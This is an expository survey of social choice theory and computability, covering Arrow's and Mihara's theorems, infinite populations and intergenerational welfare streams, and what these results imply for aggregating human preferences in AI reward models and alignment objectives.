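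For Strong Equity alone, a numerical welfare function exists exactly when the set of welfare levels is countable. Dubey and Laguzzi give a formula for seven levels and prove that with eight or more, the existence of such a function depends on the axiom of choice. In their formula, generation n contributes 1/2ⁿ if its welfare is at one of the three middle levels, 1/3ⁿ if it is at the second-highest or second-lowest level, and 1/5ⁿ if it is at the very top or bottom. A future in which everyone is at the middle level scores 1, while one in which everyone is at the top scores 1/4, the same as if everyone were at the bottom. The formula is therefore a terrible guide to policy, even though it is explicit and satisfies Strong Equity.

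With eight levels, an explicit ranking satisfies Strong Equity but no explicit numerical welfare function does. This is a counterexample to the suggestion in earlier work that explicit rankings exist exactly where numerical welfare functions do.

Every ranking that satisfies both Strong Equity and finite anonymity is non-constructive. *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice* (Serafin, 2024) shows that such a ranking can't be measurable, even with only four levels. It also shows that the existence of such a ranking doesn't imply that a free ultrafilter exists, assuming that an inaccessible cardinal is consistent with the standard axioms. Such a ranking therefore requires less of the axiom of choice than a non-dictatorial Arrovian rule does.

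### Adding up 88 generations

To run any of the explicit rules, a program needs a finite description of each stream. As in the voting theorems, the description here is another program, which outputs the welfare of any given generation as a number between 0 and 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the generations after the 88th together add at most 0.9⁸⁸/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.00094, to the sum. A program can therefore compute the sum to within 0.001 by adding the first 88 terms. The largest possible sum is 10, so this is an accuracy of one part in ten thousand. With a factor of 0.999, the same relative accuracy takes 9,206 terms.

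A program can tell which of two unequal sums is larger by adding enough terms, but it may never be able to establish that two sums are equal. Let A be the stream in which every generation has welfare 0, and let B be the same, except that generation t has welfare 1 if program e stops at step t. A program that could compare A and B exactly for every e would solve the halting problem. The same holds for any ranking that satisfies strong Pareto.

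A planner can get around this by accepting a margin of error. The program adds up the first 88 terms of each stream. If the two sums differ by more than 0.001, the stream with the larger sum is certainly better. Otherwise the program reports that the streams are too close to call, which means their true sums differ by less than 0.002. This is enough to settle both choices in the first table.

The planner can't treat "too close to call" as a tie, because A may be too close to B, and B to C, while A is clearly better than C. The planner could instead rank streams by their 88-term sums. This ranking is complete and transitive, and a program can compute it if all welfare levels are fractions, but it ignores everyone after generation 88.

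### Rules that no program can approximate

An exact test of overtaking fails on the same two streams, because B's running total moves ahead of A's and stays there if e stops, and always equals it otherwise. Allowing a margin of error doesn't help here. Suppose A is changed so that its first generation has welfare 1, and B so that generations t and t + 1 both have welfare 1 if e stops at step t. Now A stays ahead by 1 if e never stops, and B ends up ahead by 1 if it does. However many generations a program adds up with A still ahead, B could overtake A later.

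Even the halting oracle isn't enough to test for overtaking. We can search step by step for the inputs that some program accepts, and assign two generations to each step. When the search finds a new input, those generations have welfare 0 then 1 in the first stream, and 1 then 0 in the second. At all other steps, both generations have welfare 0 in both streams. If the program accepts finitely many inputs, the running totals are eventually equal and the streams tie. If it accepts infinitely many, the first stream's total falls behind and catches up infinitely often, so the second stream ranks higher. A program that could test for overtaking would therefore solve the finiteness problem, which the halting oracle can't solve.

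Long-run averages are no easier to approximate. Suppose everyone has welfare 0 until program e stops and 1 from then on. The average is 1 if e ever stops and 0 if it doesn't, so no program can always compute it to within 0.4. The mixed rule has the same problem. A program can approximate the rule's discounted part but not its lower limit. If the long run has a 20 percent weight, no program can always compute the total score to within less than 0.1.

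Equal treatment causes the trouble with these rules. If a numerical welfare function satisfies finite anonymity, and a program can approximate its value to any precision for every 0–1 stream that some program can generate, then all those streams must have the same score.

To prove this, let m be the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and let s be any other stream. For each program e, we can build a stream that copies s for as long as e runs. If e stops, we add 0s and 1s until the stream so far is a rearrangement of the first part of m, and then continue with the rest of m. For example, if s is all 1s and e stops after three steps, the new stream is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, followed by 0, 1, 0, 1, .... The new stream has the same score as m if e stops, by finite anonymity, and is s itself if e never stops. If m and s had different scores, we could determine whether e stops by approximating the new stream's score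 closely enough, which would solve the halting problem.

So no program can approximate any useful score that treats generations alike, including every anonymous formula in the table of Pareto conditions. Computable voting games can't satisfy finite anonymity either. The limit on scores doesn't apply to discounting, because discounting doesn't treat generations alike.

### When approximation is possible

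The problem disappears if each description states when a repeating pattern begins and what the pattern is, which is easy for both forest plans. If the welfare levels are fractions, a program can then calculate discounted sums and long-run averages exactly, and can test for overtaking by comparing totals over one cycle. But someone has to know the pattern in advance, as with repeating patterns of votes.

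For streams without a known pattern, a program can still approximate extinction discounting if the planner can bound how much distant generations contribute. If each generation has at most n members and at least a probability h of extinction, the generations after the Nth contribute at most n(1 − h)ᴺ/h.

Extinction discounting is well defined if the expected number of people is finite, but a program may not be able to compute it from that fact alone. Suppose the chance of surviving to generation t is 1/2ᵗ, and a search through all programs eventually finds every halting program, at most one per step and never program e before step e. Generation t has one member, plus 2ᵗ⁻ᵉ more if the search finds program e at step t. Each halting program e then adds 1/2ᵉ to the expected population. The total is finite, but no program can compute it to every desired accuracy, because that would solve the halting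 problem. Real populations won't behave like this, but a planner who wants a program to apply extinction discounting needs an actual bound, such as a minimum chance of extinction and a maximum population.

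## Is the population an AI serves infinite, open-ended or only large?

Mihara's theorem that a computable Arrovian rule must have a dictator concerns a population with no last member, and the results on endless welfare streams make the same assumption. A developer who wants an AI system to serve everyone it affects may not have that kind of population in mind. "Everyone" could mean at least four things:

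| Population | Example | Does Mihara's theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and infinite | All future generations, with no end date | Yes |
| Finitely many people, infinitely many possible states of the world | Experts advising on a new medicine | Yes, but the dictator is one person in one state |
| Finite, with no upper limit | Voters under an election law | No |
| Fixed and very large | Everyone who will live in the next 500 million years | No |

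### One expert in one state of the world

Mihara imagines a regulator that has to choose a policy for a new medicine, such as "prescription only" or "experimental use only on nonhumans". The experts it consults don't want to give definite answers because too much is still unknown, so the regulator specifies possible states of the world. Each state includes, among other things, the benefits of a dozen years of research if the medicine stays experimental, and the number of deaths a permissive policy would cause over a decade. An expert can answer with a rule, such as choosing "prescription only" if that would cause fewer than 500 deaths, and allowing only experiments otherwise.

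Mihara counts each expert in each state as a separate individual, so ten experts and infinitely many states make an infinite society. An expert's rule describes infinitely many preferences in finite terms, as the theorem requires. The experts don't have to estimate probabilities.

A dictator in this society is one expert's preference in one state. Suppose it is expert 4's preference in a state where the permissive policy causes 2,000 deaths. The regulator then does whatever expert 4 would want if the policy caused 2,000 deaths, even if the evidence suggests it would cause 20, which would be a strange way to regulate medicines. This is still less sinister than a human dictator, because expert 4's preferences in all the other states don't affect the decision, except perhaps to break ties.

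The regulator can avoid the infinite society by asking the experts for probabilities. Each expert could then weigh the states and submit a single ranking of the policies, and Arrow's original theorem would apply to the ten experts. The example also probably doesn't need infinitely many states, because deaths from a medicine can't exceed the population, and any measure of research benefits, rounded to the nearest dollar, has a maximum. The infinite version fits better when a relevant quantity has no obvious maximum, such as the number of generations before humanity dies out.

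Laguzzi (2020), in *The non-democratic side of regular sets*, supports Mihara's interpretation with the example of a single person who wavers between two candidates until the moment of voting. Each earlier instant counts as an individual with its own preference, and the final vote aggregates these preferences. With three or more candidates, a computable Arrovian rule would make the person vote as they felt at one instant. But people change their minds only finitely often, so here too the population seems to be infinite only because of how the model is set up.

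### Electorates with no maximum size

Kumabe and Mihara distinguish rules for a fixed infinite population from rules for a "variable population", where each election has finitely many voters but there is no upper limit on their number. A single program can compute majority voting between x and y for all such elections. It adds one to a counter for each ballot that favors x, subtracts one for each ballot that favors y, and checks whether the result is positive or negative after the last ballot. A single program can also compute the Borda count by keeping a running total for each alternative.

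Mihara's theorem doesn't apply to a finite population. In its proof, voter u prefers x if program e has stopped within u steps. With n voters, the ballots depend on at most the first n steps of e, so the outcome of the vote can't show whether e would stop later.

Arrow's theorem still applies to an electorate of any given size, so an Arrovian rule has a dictator for every number of voters, though not necessarily the same one. For example, a rule can follow the newest voter's preferences and use the next newest voter's wherever the newest is indifferent. A program can easily execute this rule, and no one remains dictator for long in a growing population. *Social Choice with Infinite Populations* (1997) constructs rules for infinite populations from limits of individual preferences. These rules have no dictator, but the abstract describes them as "limits of dictatorial rules".

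Jerry Kelly studied uncomputable rules for variable electorates in *Social choice and computational complexity* (1988). According to Mihara, Kelly wanted to know which properties of majority voting make it computable, and so looked for uncomputable rules with some of those properties but not all. The usual list of properties comes from Kenneth May, who proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats voters alike (anonymity), treats the options alike (neutrality), and lets any extra vote for an option break a tie in its favor (positive responsiveness).

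Since these three conditions leave only one rule for each number of voters, any rule that satisfies them all is computable. Simple examples, which are not taken from Kelly's article, show that no two of them are enough. They use K, the set from the halting problem that no program can decide, and assume that every voter prefers one option to the other:

| Condition dropped | An uncomputable rule that meets the other two |
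|---|---|
| Anonymity | Majority vote, but with 2n voters an even split goes to voter 1's choice if n is in K and to voter 2's if it isn't |
| Neutrality | Majority vote, but with 2n voters an even split goes to x if n is in K and to y if it isn't |
| Positive responsiveness | With n voters, an option needs more than half the votes if n is in K and more than two thirds if it isn't; otherwise there is a tie |

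These rules are as artificial as the earlier example that copies voter 1 or voter 2. Arrow's conditions do not require a rule for an open-ended electorate to be uncomputable, and it will be only if someone deliberately makes it so or adopts conditions loose enough to allow such a rule.

### Majorities that never settle

It is tempting to think of an infinite population as what a growing one eventually becomes, and to give it whatever result the growing one approaches. But there may be no such result. Suppose voters arrive in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the blocks alternate between x and y:

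| Voters so far | Latest block prefers | Votes for x | Share for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | y | 1 | 33.3% |
| 7 | x | 5 | 71.4% |
| 15 | y | 5 | 33.3% |
| 31 | x | 21 | 67.7% |
| 63 | y | 21 | 33.3% |
| 127 | x | 85 | 66.9% |

The share of voters who favor x swings between about one third and two thirds forever, and the majority changes sides in every block. This would happen even with ordinary voters if each generation were twice as large as the last and disagreed with its parents.

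*May's Theorem with an Infinite Population* (Fey, 2002) uses almost the same blocks in studying how majority voting between two options could work with infinitely many voters. Counting votes doesn't work, because the group of every third voter and the group of remaining voters are infinite and the same size. Fey replaces the count with *density*, the limit of an option's share among the first n voters as n grows. The group of every third voter then makes up one third of the population.

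Fey proves a version of May's theorem for votes that have a density. It replaces anonymity with a weaker condition, which requires the result to stay the same when voters change places, as long as the share of the first n voters who move beyond position n shrinks to zero as n grows. It also requires a tie to break only when an option gains a positive share of the population. Majority voting by density is the only rule that satisfies these conditions and neutrality. The rule is rather indecisive. If each voter decides by coin toss, the density is almost certain to be one half, which makes the result a tie.

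The alternating blocks have no density, so the theorem gives no result for them. A free ultrafilter can force a limit by determining which population sizes count. If it counts the sizes 3, 15, 63 and so on, the limiting share for x is one third and y wins. If it counts 7, 31, 127 and so on, the limiting share is two thirds and x wins. The choice between these sets of sizes is arbitrary in the same way as the choice between even- and odd-numbered voters in Fishburn's voting rules.

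Majority voting also stops being computable in the limit, even on votes that have a density, for the same reason that no program can always approximate a long-run average of welfare.

*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) avoids these problems by requiring an infinite electorate to come with a measure that gives the whole population a size of 1. Otherwise, competing groups might all have infinite size, and nobody could compare them. This works for a continuum of voters in which each individual's share is zero, but not for an endless sequence of people who all count equally, because their shares would add up to either zero or infinity.

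### Infinite models of a finite future

Even if the real population is finite, an infinite model might be a good approximation. Laguzzi defends using such models by citing Robert Aumann's model of a market with a continuum of traders, which Aumann compared to treating a fluid as continuous instead of tracking every particle. Perfect competition means no single trader can affect the price. This is exactly true only with infinitely many traders, and Aumann stressed that the model's main result is false for any finite number. Laguzzi takes this to show that an infinite population can express an economic idea better than a realistic population can.

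Finite estimates of the number of future people are large. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, quote the economist Geir Asheim's estimate of about 70 million billion, which assumes another 500 million years of habitable Earth, a stable population of 10 billion and an average life of 73 years. They replace this population with an infinite one, but they build it from a sequence of longer and longer finite futures, so that each definition has a finite counterpart.

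This method shows that a ranking can seem perfectly patient while giving almost all the weight to the first half of the generations, a flaw that is easy to miss if one starts with an infinite future. Suppose the discount factor approaches 1 as the number of generations grows. In the limit, delaying everyone's benefits by one generation makes no difference to the ranking. Yet with a factor of 0.999 and 20,000 generations, the first 10,000 have 99.995 percent of the total weight, and this share approaches 100 percent if the number of generations grows fast enough. Khan and Stinchcombe therefore require the ranking to stay the same when the first and second halves of the generations swap places. Of the weightings they consider, only equal weights meet this requirement.

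They apply the model to a fishery that each generation can use at a safe rate or overexploit at some risk of wiping out the fish. With any fixed discount factor below 1, the policy with the highest discounted sum is certain to destroy the fishery eventually. With equal weights, no policy does better than fishing at the safe rate forever. A planner can learn something from this about long finite futures, which is what Litak's "Hildenbrand criterion" requires of infinite models. But the contrast would be less sharp in reality, because as the discount factor approaches 1, the fish become almost certain to survive past any given date, and that date could be the end of humanity.

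Khan and Stinchcombe's construction also relies on a free ultrafilter, which gives every bounded sequence of averages a limit, including the shares in the alternating blocks. Fatalini and Serafin quote Skala's economic version of the philosopher's complaint about arbitrariness. Skala objects that if infinite societies approximate real ones, economic phenomena end up depending on questions about the foundations of mathematics. An economic theory would then have to help identify the "correct" mathematics, and Skala considers a theory that can't do this irrelevant.

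Mihara's theorem approximates finite societies better than Fishburn's does. Arrovian rules always have a dictator in finite societies, and Mihara's theorem shows that computable Arrovian rules also have one in infinite societies, so the result does not change suddenly in the limit. But for someone who cares only about finite societies, this result adds nothing to Arrow's theorem.

The proof is more informative about finite populations, because the halting problem has a finite counterpart. Suppose the 70 million billion people in Asheim's estimate vote as in the proof, and a planner has only the short description of their votes. To learn which option has a majority, the planner must find out whether program e stops within about 35 million billion steps, and no general method is much faster than running the program. The majority is computable, but finding it from the short description can take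 just over a year at a billion steps per second.

### Will there be a last person?

The physical case against an infinite population is strong. The aging sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. Moving to other stars would postpone extinction, perhaps for a very long time, but on the standard picture of an expanding universe, only a finite amount of matter and energy will ever be within reach. This probably limits the number of people who can ever live.

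A population that is certain to be finite may still have no known maximum size. If humanity had a 10 percent chance of dying out in each generation, it would almost certainly die out eventually, but it could last any number of generations first. The chance of lasting 100 generations would be about 0.003 percent. Such an electorate seems best described as open-ended, and majority voting is computable for open-ended electorates.

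A planner has to act before everyone has voted. A majority vote of the people alive today leaves out everyone born later, and a vote of everyone who ever lives would come too late to guide any decision. The planner could hold a new vote as each generation arrives, but the result may keep changing, as in the example of the alternating blocks.

To account for every possible future, a planner could treat each possible extinction date as a state of the world. There are then infinitely many possible people, although each possible history contains only finitely many. Mihara's theorem therefore applies to any Arrovian rule for this society of possible people, even if humanity is certain to end. Extinction discounting avoids this result by using probabilities and amounts of welfare, which Arrow's framework excludes. How much the theorem matters here depends on whether possible people should get a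 vote merely because they might exist.

### Preferences of people who don't exist yet

People who don't exist have no preferences to report, so someone else has to supply them. Mihara therefore treats future people's preferences as imagined and requires them to be describable. An AI system's predictions meet this condition automatically.

Mihara explains how future preferences can be inputs, but not whose preferences to include. In Arrow's framework, the list of individuals is the same whichever alternative society chooses. But as the philosopher Derek Parfit emphasized, a policy on energy or housing affects who meets whom and when they have children, and therefore who is born. If policies x and y lead to different future populations, the planner could include only people who will exist under both, but there might soon be no such people. Including everyone who might exist is also awkward,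 because people who would be born only under x may prefer x for that reason, and people who would be born only under y may likewise prefer y.

Predicted preferences also become less informative the further ahead they reach. There may be some evidence about the next few generations, but a model will eventually have to use a default, such as assuming that everyone born after the year 3000 agrees about x and y. If the model's output includes that date, the planner can use the computable rule for votes with finitely many exceptions, which has no dictator. But the assumed preferences would then override those of everyone alive today and of every future generation for which there is any evidence.

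## What do the theorems rule out for AI systems built on human preferences?

Mihara's theorem applies to an AI system's objective if seven premises hold:

1. The system is a program.
2. The population whose preferences count is infinite.
3. The system uses only people's rankings of the options, not how strongly they prefer one to another.
4. The objective satisfies Independence.
5. The objective satisfies Unanimity.
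6. The objective is a complete and transitive ranking of at least three options.
7. Given any valid description of the votes on two options, the system always finds the objective's exact ranking of them.

An AI objective that meets all the premises of Mihara's theorem has a dictator, so developers who want to avoid one must give up at least one premise. Replacing the infinite population with a finite one isn't enough, because Arrow's original theorem then implies a dictator whether or not the aggregation rule is computable. Neither theorem applies if developers drop Independence or Unanimity, use inputs other than rankings, or stop requiring the result to be a complete and transitive ranking. Mihara's theorem therefore matters mainly to someone who hoped to keep all of Arrow's conditions and avoid a dictator by including infinitely many people, as Fishburn's theorem seems to allow.

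### More computing power and approximate answers

Developers can't give up the first premise. A faster or more intelligent AI system is still a program, and so is one that rewrites itself, because a single program can simulate the original and all its later versions. A system that is better at mathematics could settle more of the hard votes, for example by proving that a particular search never ends, but any one program would still fail on infinitely many of them. Giving up the premise would mean assuming an oracle, as Mihara (1999) does.

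A real system that only receives descriptions up to some maximum length, such as a million characters, could look up the right answers in a table, because there are finitely many such descriptions. But someone has to fill in the table, and no program can do that for every maximum length, since such a program would compute the whole rule.

Giving up exact answers is much easier, and AI developers already do it. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a possibly infinite population as a probability distribution over preferences, from which the system sees only a random sample. For one yes-or-no question, about 26,500 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the share in favor to within one percentage point with 99 percent confidence, however large the population is. The paper extends this kind of guarantee to many questions at once. The more varied the policies the system could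 adopt, the larger the sample must be. With a large enough sample, a majority vote within it satisfies nearly as many of the population's preferences as any available policy could.

Sampling changes the objective as well as the accuracy, though. It is impossible to give everyone in an infinite sequence of people the same chance of being drawn, so some people must be more likely to be drawn. Suppose the first million people have 99.9 percent of the probability. If the first two million people prefer y to x and everyone after them prefers x, a sample will almost certainly favor y. That is the right answer by Qiu's standard, but an Arrovian rule without a dictator would choose x, since all but finitely many people prefer it. Qiu also proves versions of Arrow's theorem for samples when questions have three or more possible outcomes, so sampling doesn't remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions.

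### Using the strength of preferences

According to *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Arrow's theorem depends on an often hidden assumption that the inputs are rankings and that nobody can compare one person's gains with another's. With more information, rules without a dictator become possible. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, likewise says that the constraints behind Arrow's theorem "may not apply to AI systems". (Eckersley counts incentive compatibility among these constraints, but that belongs to the related Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.)

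The best-known rule of this kind is a weighted sum of individual utilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that social utility must take this form if each individual and society as a whole satisfy the standard axioms for choosing between lotteries, and if society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites this theorem to justify using such sums as objectives for AI systems.

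Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights for adding up people's utilities. If one person gains 3 units from x instead of y and another loses 2, the unweighted sum favors x. But a utility scale has no natural unit. Doubling every number on the second person's scale changes none of that person's choices, yet the loss becomes 4 and the sum favors y.

The usual statistical model of human feedback hides this choice. It assumes that people pick the better of two responses more reliably when the difference in utility is larger. A person who picks one response 95 percent of the time then counts as having a preference three times as strong as that of someone who picks it 73 percent of the time. The first person may in fact have the stronger preference, or may just be more decisive.

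### Giving up Independence or Unanimity

Most social choice theorists would give up Independence. The usual reward models already violate it because, in the idealized case, they rank responses by Borda score. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers first replace the conflicting labels for each pair of responses with the majority's choice. The reward model then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win and also violates Independence. Without Independence, a program may need people's preferences about every option to compare just two, which is a problem if there are infinitely many options.

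Giving up Unanimity alone gains little. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cites Robert Wilson's 1972 theorem, which replaces Unanimity with the weaker condition that the rule must not settle any comparison in advance. For a finite population, dropping Unanimity adds only rules that either ignore everyone's preferences on some comparisons or reverse the preferences of one particular person. Developers may still have good reason to override a unanimous preference, for example if it rests on a factual mistake, but they are then relying on something other than people's preferences.

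### Allowing "not comparable"

An AI system can choose an action without ranking every possible outcome, but a reward model ranks all responses because it gives each one a number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that no reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if they contain a cycle. It also shows that in any cycle of more than three options, some three of them form a cycle. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. If a majority prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and otherwise A, C and D do.

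Eckersley proposes objectives that can leave two outcomes incomparable. This breaks a cycle only if at least two of its comparisons become undecided. In Condorcet's cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the objective keeps the first two preferences, transitivity makes it prefer A to C, so it can't leave only A and C undecided. It can keep at most one of the three majority preferences.

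Two other papers criticize the preference data that developers collect. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators usually have to state a preference even when they find two responses incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that preference data are a reliable guide to human values only if people have a preference between every two options. When forced choices split evenly, developers can't tell from those choices alone whether people disagree, don't care, or find the choice hard.

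Allowing incomparability creates a problem when the system has to act. *The Specification Trap* (2025) says that the system must then use hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily or ask a human each time, which doesn't scale. Eckersley lists similar possibilities, including doing nothing, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing is not neutral if inaction is itself one of the incomparable options. Still, a system that reports hard cases gives people a chance to decide them, unlike one that outputs a number for everything.

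### Equal treatment of an infinite population

An objective can avoid Mihara's theorem and still be uncomputable. Suppose an objective satisfies Unanimity and finite anonymity, meaning that its results don't change when finitely many people trade preferences. Then no program can apply it to every infinite population that a program can describe. This is true even if the objective violates Independence, uses the strength of preferences or leaves some options incomparable.

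The proof adapts the one for scores of welfare streams. It uses three populations that differ only in their preferences between x and y. In the first everyone prefers x, in the second everyone prefers y, and in the third the two preferences alternate. By Unanimity, the first two give opposite results, so the third population's result must differ from at least one of theirs, say the first's.

As with the streams, for any program e we can describe a population that matches the first if e never halts and is a finite rearrangement of the third if e halts. A program that could compute the result would therefore solve the halting problem.

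Even the most cautious objective, which ranks x above y only if everybody prefers x, is uncomputable, because the system can find a dissenter if there is one but can't always confirm that there are none.

For an infinite population, the theorems therefore rule out an AI system that always gives exact answers about any of the following:

- a complete Arrovian ranking without a dictator
- any objective that satisfies both Unanimity and finite anonymity
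- a complete ranking of all welfare streams that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity

The problem with the last of these extends beyond programs to all explicit rules, none of which can be proved to meet the conditions. Fatalini and Serafin quote the economist Susumu Cato, who says that another social welfare function, whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, "exists, but it is invisible to us". Accepting that axiom does not give developers a rule they can implement.

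Developers can still use any rule for a fixed, finite population. For an infinite population, a program can approximate sums that give distant people less weight, apply rules to votes with known patterns, or rank some options by the preferences of a finite group.

### How particular designs fare

| Design | Which premises it drops | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on finitely many comparisons | Infinite population, Independence, exact answers | The ranking depends on which people and responses the developers sampled |
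| Weighted sum of utilities | Rankings as the only input | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Infinite population, complete ranking | Idealized preferences may be uncomputable |
| System that may answer "not comparable" | Complete ranking | It still has to act |
| System that keeps revising its answer | Exact answers at a definite time | If it keeps Arrow's conditions without a dictator, it can't always settle on the right answer |
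| System that chooses at random | A single fixed ranking | Unlucky draws, and unequal chances if the population is infinite |

A trained reward model is always computable, since it is a program that scores any response it receives. That doesn't guarantee that its scores reflect the preferences developers meant to aggregate. The theorems show that, however much data developers collect, the model's ranking can't exactly satisfy all of Arrow's conditions, including non-dictatorship, for an infinite population. They don't show that the model must do badly when it extends the judgments of a few sampled people to everyone else.

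A weighted sum over infinitely many people is also possible if everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the weights have a finite total. If the weights halve from each person to the next, for instance, the first twenty people have 99.9999 percent of the total. Weights that shrink more slowly spread influence more widely, but the weights can't all be equal. No one is a dictator in such a sum, because other people's large gains can outweigh one person's small loss.

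The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Because the proposal starts from people now alive, it doesn't need an infinite population. It also doesn't need a complete ranking, because the system would act only where those people's idealized wishes largely agree. Yudkowsky didn't specify a rule precisely enough to test it against Arrow's other conditions.

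For this proposal, computability can be a problem even with only one person. Suppose someone prefers y to x, would switch if they found a counterexample to a certain mathematical conjecture, and would never stop looking for one. Their preference after unlimited reflection depends on whether the search ever succeeds, and no program can determine this for every such search. Limiting the reflection to a thousand years of thought makes the answer computable in principle, but the answer may then depend on the limit chosen.

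### What randomness can and can't do

A program without coin flips can replace one that uses them to compute a fixed social ranking, if the original is right with probability at least two thirds for every valid description. The replacement works by trying every sequence of flips.

For example, suppose that of the eight sequences of three flips, the random program has answered x for four and y for one, and is still running for the other three. Neither answer has more than half, so the ordinary program goes on to longer sequences. With five flips there are 32 sequences, and if 18 of them lead to x, the probability of x is at least 56 percent. The wrong answer can never have more than one third, so x is right. This method is slow because each extra flip doubles the number of sequences, but it always finishes. Randomness with a bounded chance of error may save time, but it doesn't let a program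 solve any problem that was uncomputable without it.

The argument assumes a fair coin, or one whose bias a program can calculate. A coin whose exact bias encoded the halting problem would be an oracle, and nobody knows how to make one.

Randomness is more useful when the rule itself is a lottery, with no fixed ranking to find. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that Arrow's theorem applies to deterministic rules. In a *random dictatorship*, the system draws one person at random and follows that person's ranking. Each draw gives a complete and transitive ranking, the system always respects unanimous preferences, and no one is certain to prevail. This also works for an infinite population. The system can flip a fair coin until it lands heads and follow voter n if n tails came first, so voter 0 is chosen with probability one half, voter 1 with probability one quarter,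 and so on.

Wojtowicz and colleagues study random dictatorship for finitely many people and show that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In their model, a single AI system that answers partly at random can give everyone the same expected welfare as drawing a new person at random to make each decision, either exactly or as closely as the developers like.

Extreme views are a problem for this rule. With a million people, it has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing an option that one person loves and all the others detest. A system that faced a billion such decisions would choose such an option about a thousand times.

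*Maximal lotteries* avoid this by using the sizes of majorities. In Conitzer and colleagues' example with 23 voters, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. No option beats this lottery on average. Against the lottery, for example, A wins by 1 vote with probability 7/11 (when B is drawn) and loses by 7 votes with probability 1/11 (when C is drawn), so its average margin is zero. The Borda count chose C, which the lottery is least likely to pick.

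Halpern and colleagues describe a related family of training methods, called Nash learning from human feedback, that use the pairwise preferences directly instead of first turning them into scores, so a cycle causes no contradiction. These methods don't help when the population is infinite and everyone counts equally, because the system would still need the size of each majority, which no program can always approximate.

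### Does Arrow's theorem make alignment impossible?

Some papers infer from Arrow's theorem that AI alignment must fail. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concludes from theorems by Arrow and Amartya Sen that "universal AI alignment using RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] is impossible". Mishra assumes that finitely many annotators submit rankings and that the rule for combining them satisfies Unanimity, Independence and transitivity. Under these assumptions, Arrow's theorem does imply that one annotator is a dictator. But the usual reward models violate Independence, so the theorem doesn't show that they have a dictator.

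Sen's theorem, from 1970, doesn't use Independence or transitivity. It shows that a rule can't always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of two people the final say over some private matter. Mishra illustrates it with two annotators and three statements that a model might make about a political party:

1. The party is fascist.
2. The party is not fascist.
3. It's complicated.

The first annotator ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and has the final say between 1 and 3. The second ranks them 2, 3, 1 and has the final say between 2 and 3. The ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both annotators' rights and their only unanimous preference, 3 over 1, so the example doesn't lead to an inconsistency, as Mishra says it does. It would if the second annotator ranked the statements 1, 2, 3. Their rights would then put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, while both annotators would prefer 1 to 2, which makes a cycle.

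Even with a correct example, Sen's theorem shows only that such conflicts can occur, not that real users' preferences conflict in this way. It therefore doesn't justify Mishra's conclusion that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some way. Developers could also give up Unanimity here by ignoring people's preferences about other people's private matters.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, take Arrow's theorem to mean that no coherent definition of society's best interest is also fair and non-dictatorial. The theorem doesn't show this, because a definition of society's interests can count how much people gain or lose. A sum of utilities, whatever its faults, is coherent and has no dictator. The paper's main argument, that AI will amplify conflicts people already have, doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem.

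Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Eckersley for the claim that no single objective meets every reasonable requirement. Großmann also uses undecidability results, but these concern whether someone can check that a system meets a given target, which could be impossible in general even if everybody agreed on the target. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes Arrow's theorem among the limits on controlling AI, also citing Eckersley, who doubts that the theorem applies. Arrow's theorem is a good example of a problem that Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) warn about in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of impossibility theorems, which is that some are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

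No AI paper seems to apply Lewis's or Mihara's theorem directly. Livson and Prokopenko, who cite Mihara, write about logic and social choice, and Hall's survey is purely mathematical. Qiu allows for an infinite population but discusses neither theorem. The claims about alignment all rely on results for finite populations, where every rule is computable.

A weaker argument survives these objections. If developers have only rankings from finitely many people and want neither a dictator nor cycles, they must violate Unanimity or Independence. Many rules remain, and they can give different results for the same votes, as the three methods in the 23-voter example do. The preference data don't show which rule is right. People can't settle this by voting on the rule, because someone first has to choose how to count those votes. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly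 concludes that alignment can't rely only on observed preferences and that developers need to choose some principles in advance. The need for such choices makes "aligned with human preferences" an incomplete description of a goal, but it doesn't make the goal unreachable.

Eckersley's stronger argument also applies to objectives that use the strength of preferences. It relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. One shows that every complete ranking of populations has at least one of six implications that most people find hard to accept. For example, an objective that adds up welfare ranks 1.1 trillion people with welfare 1 above 10 billion people with welfare 100. Averaging avoids this, but it can favor adding a few people who suffer terribly over adding many whose lives are good but slightly below average.

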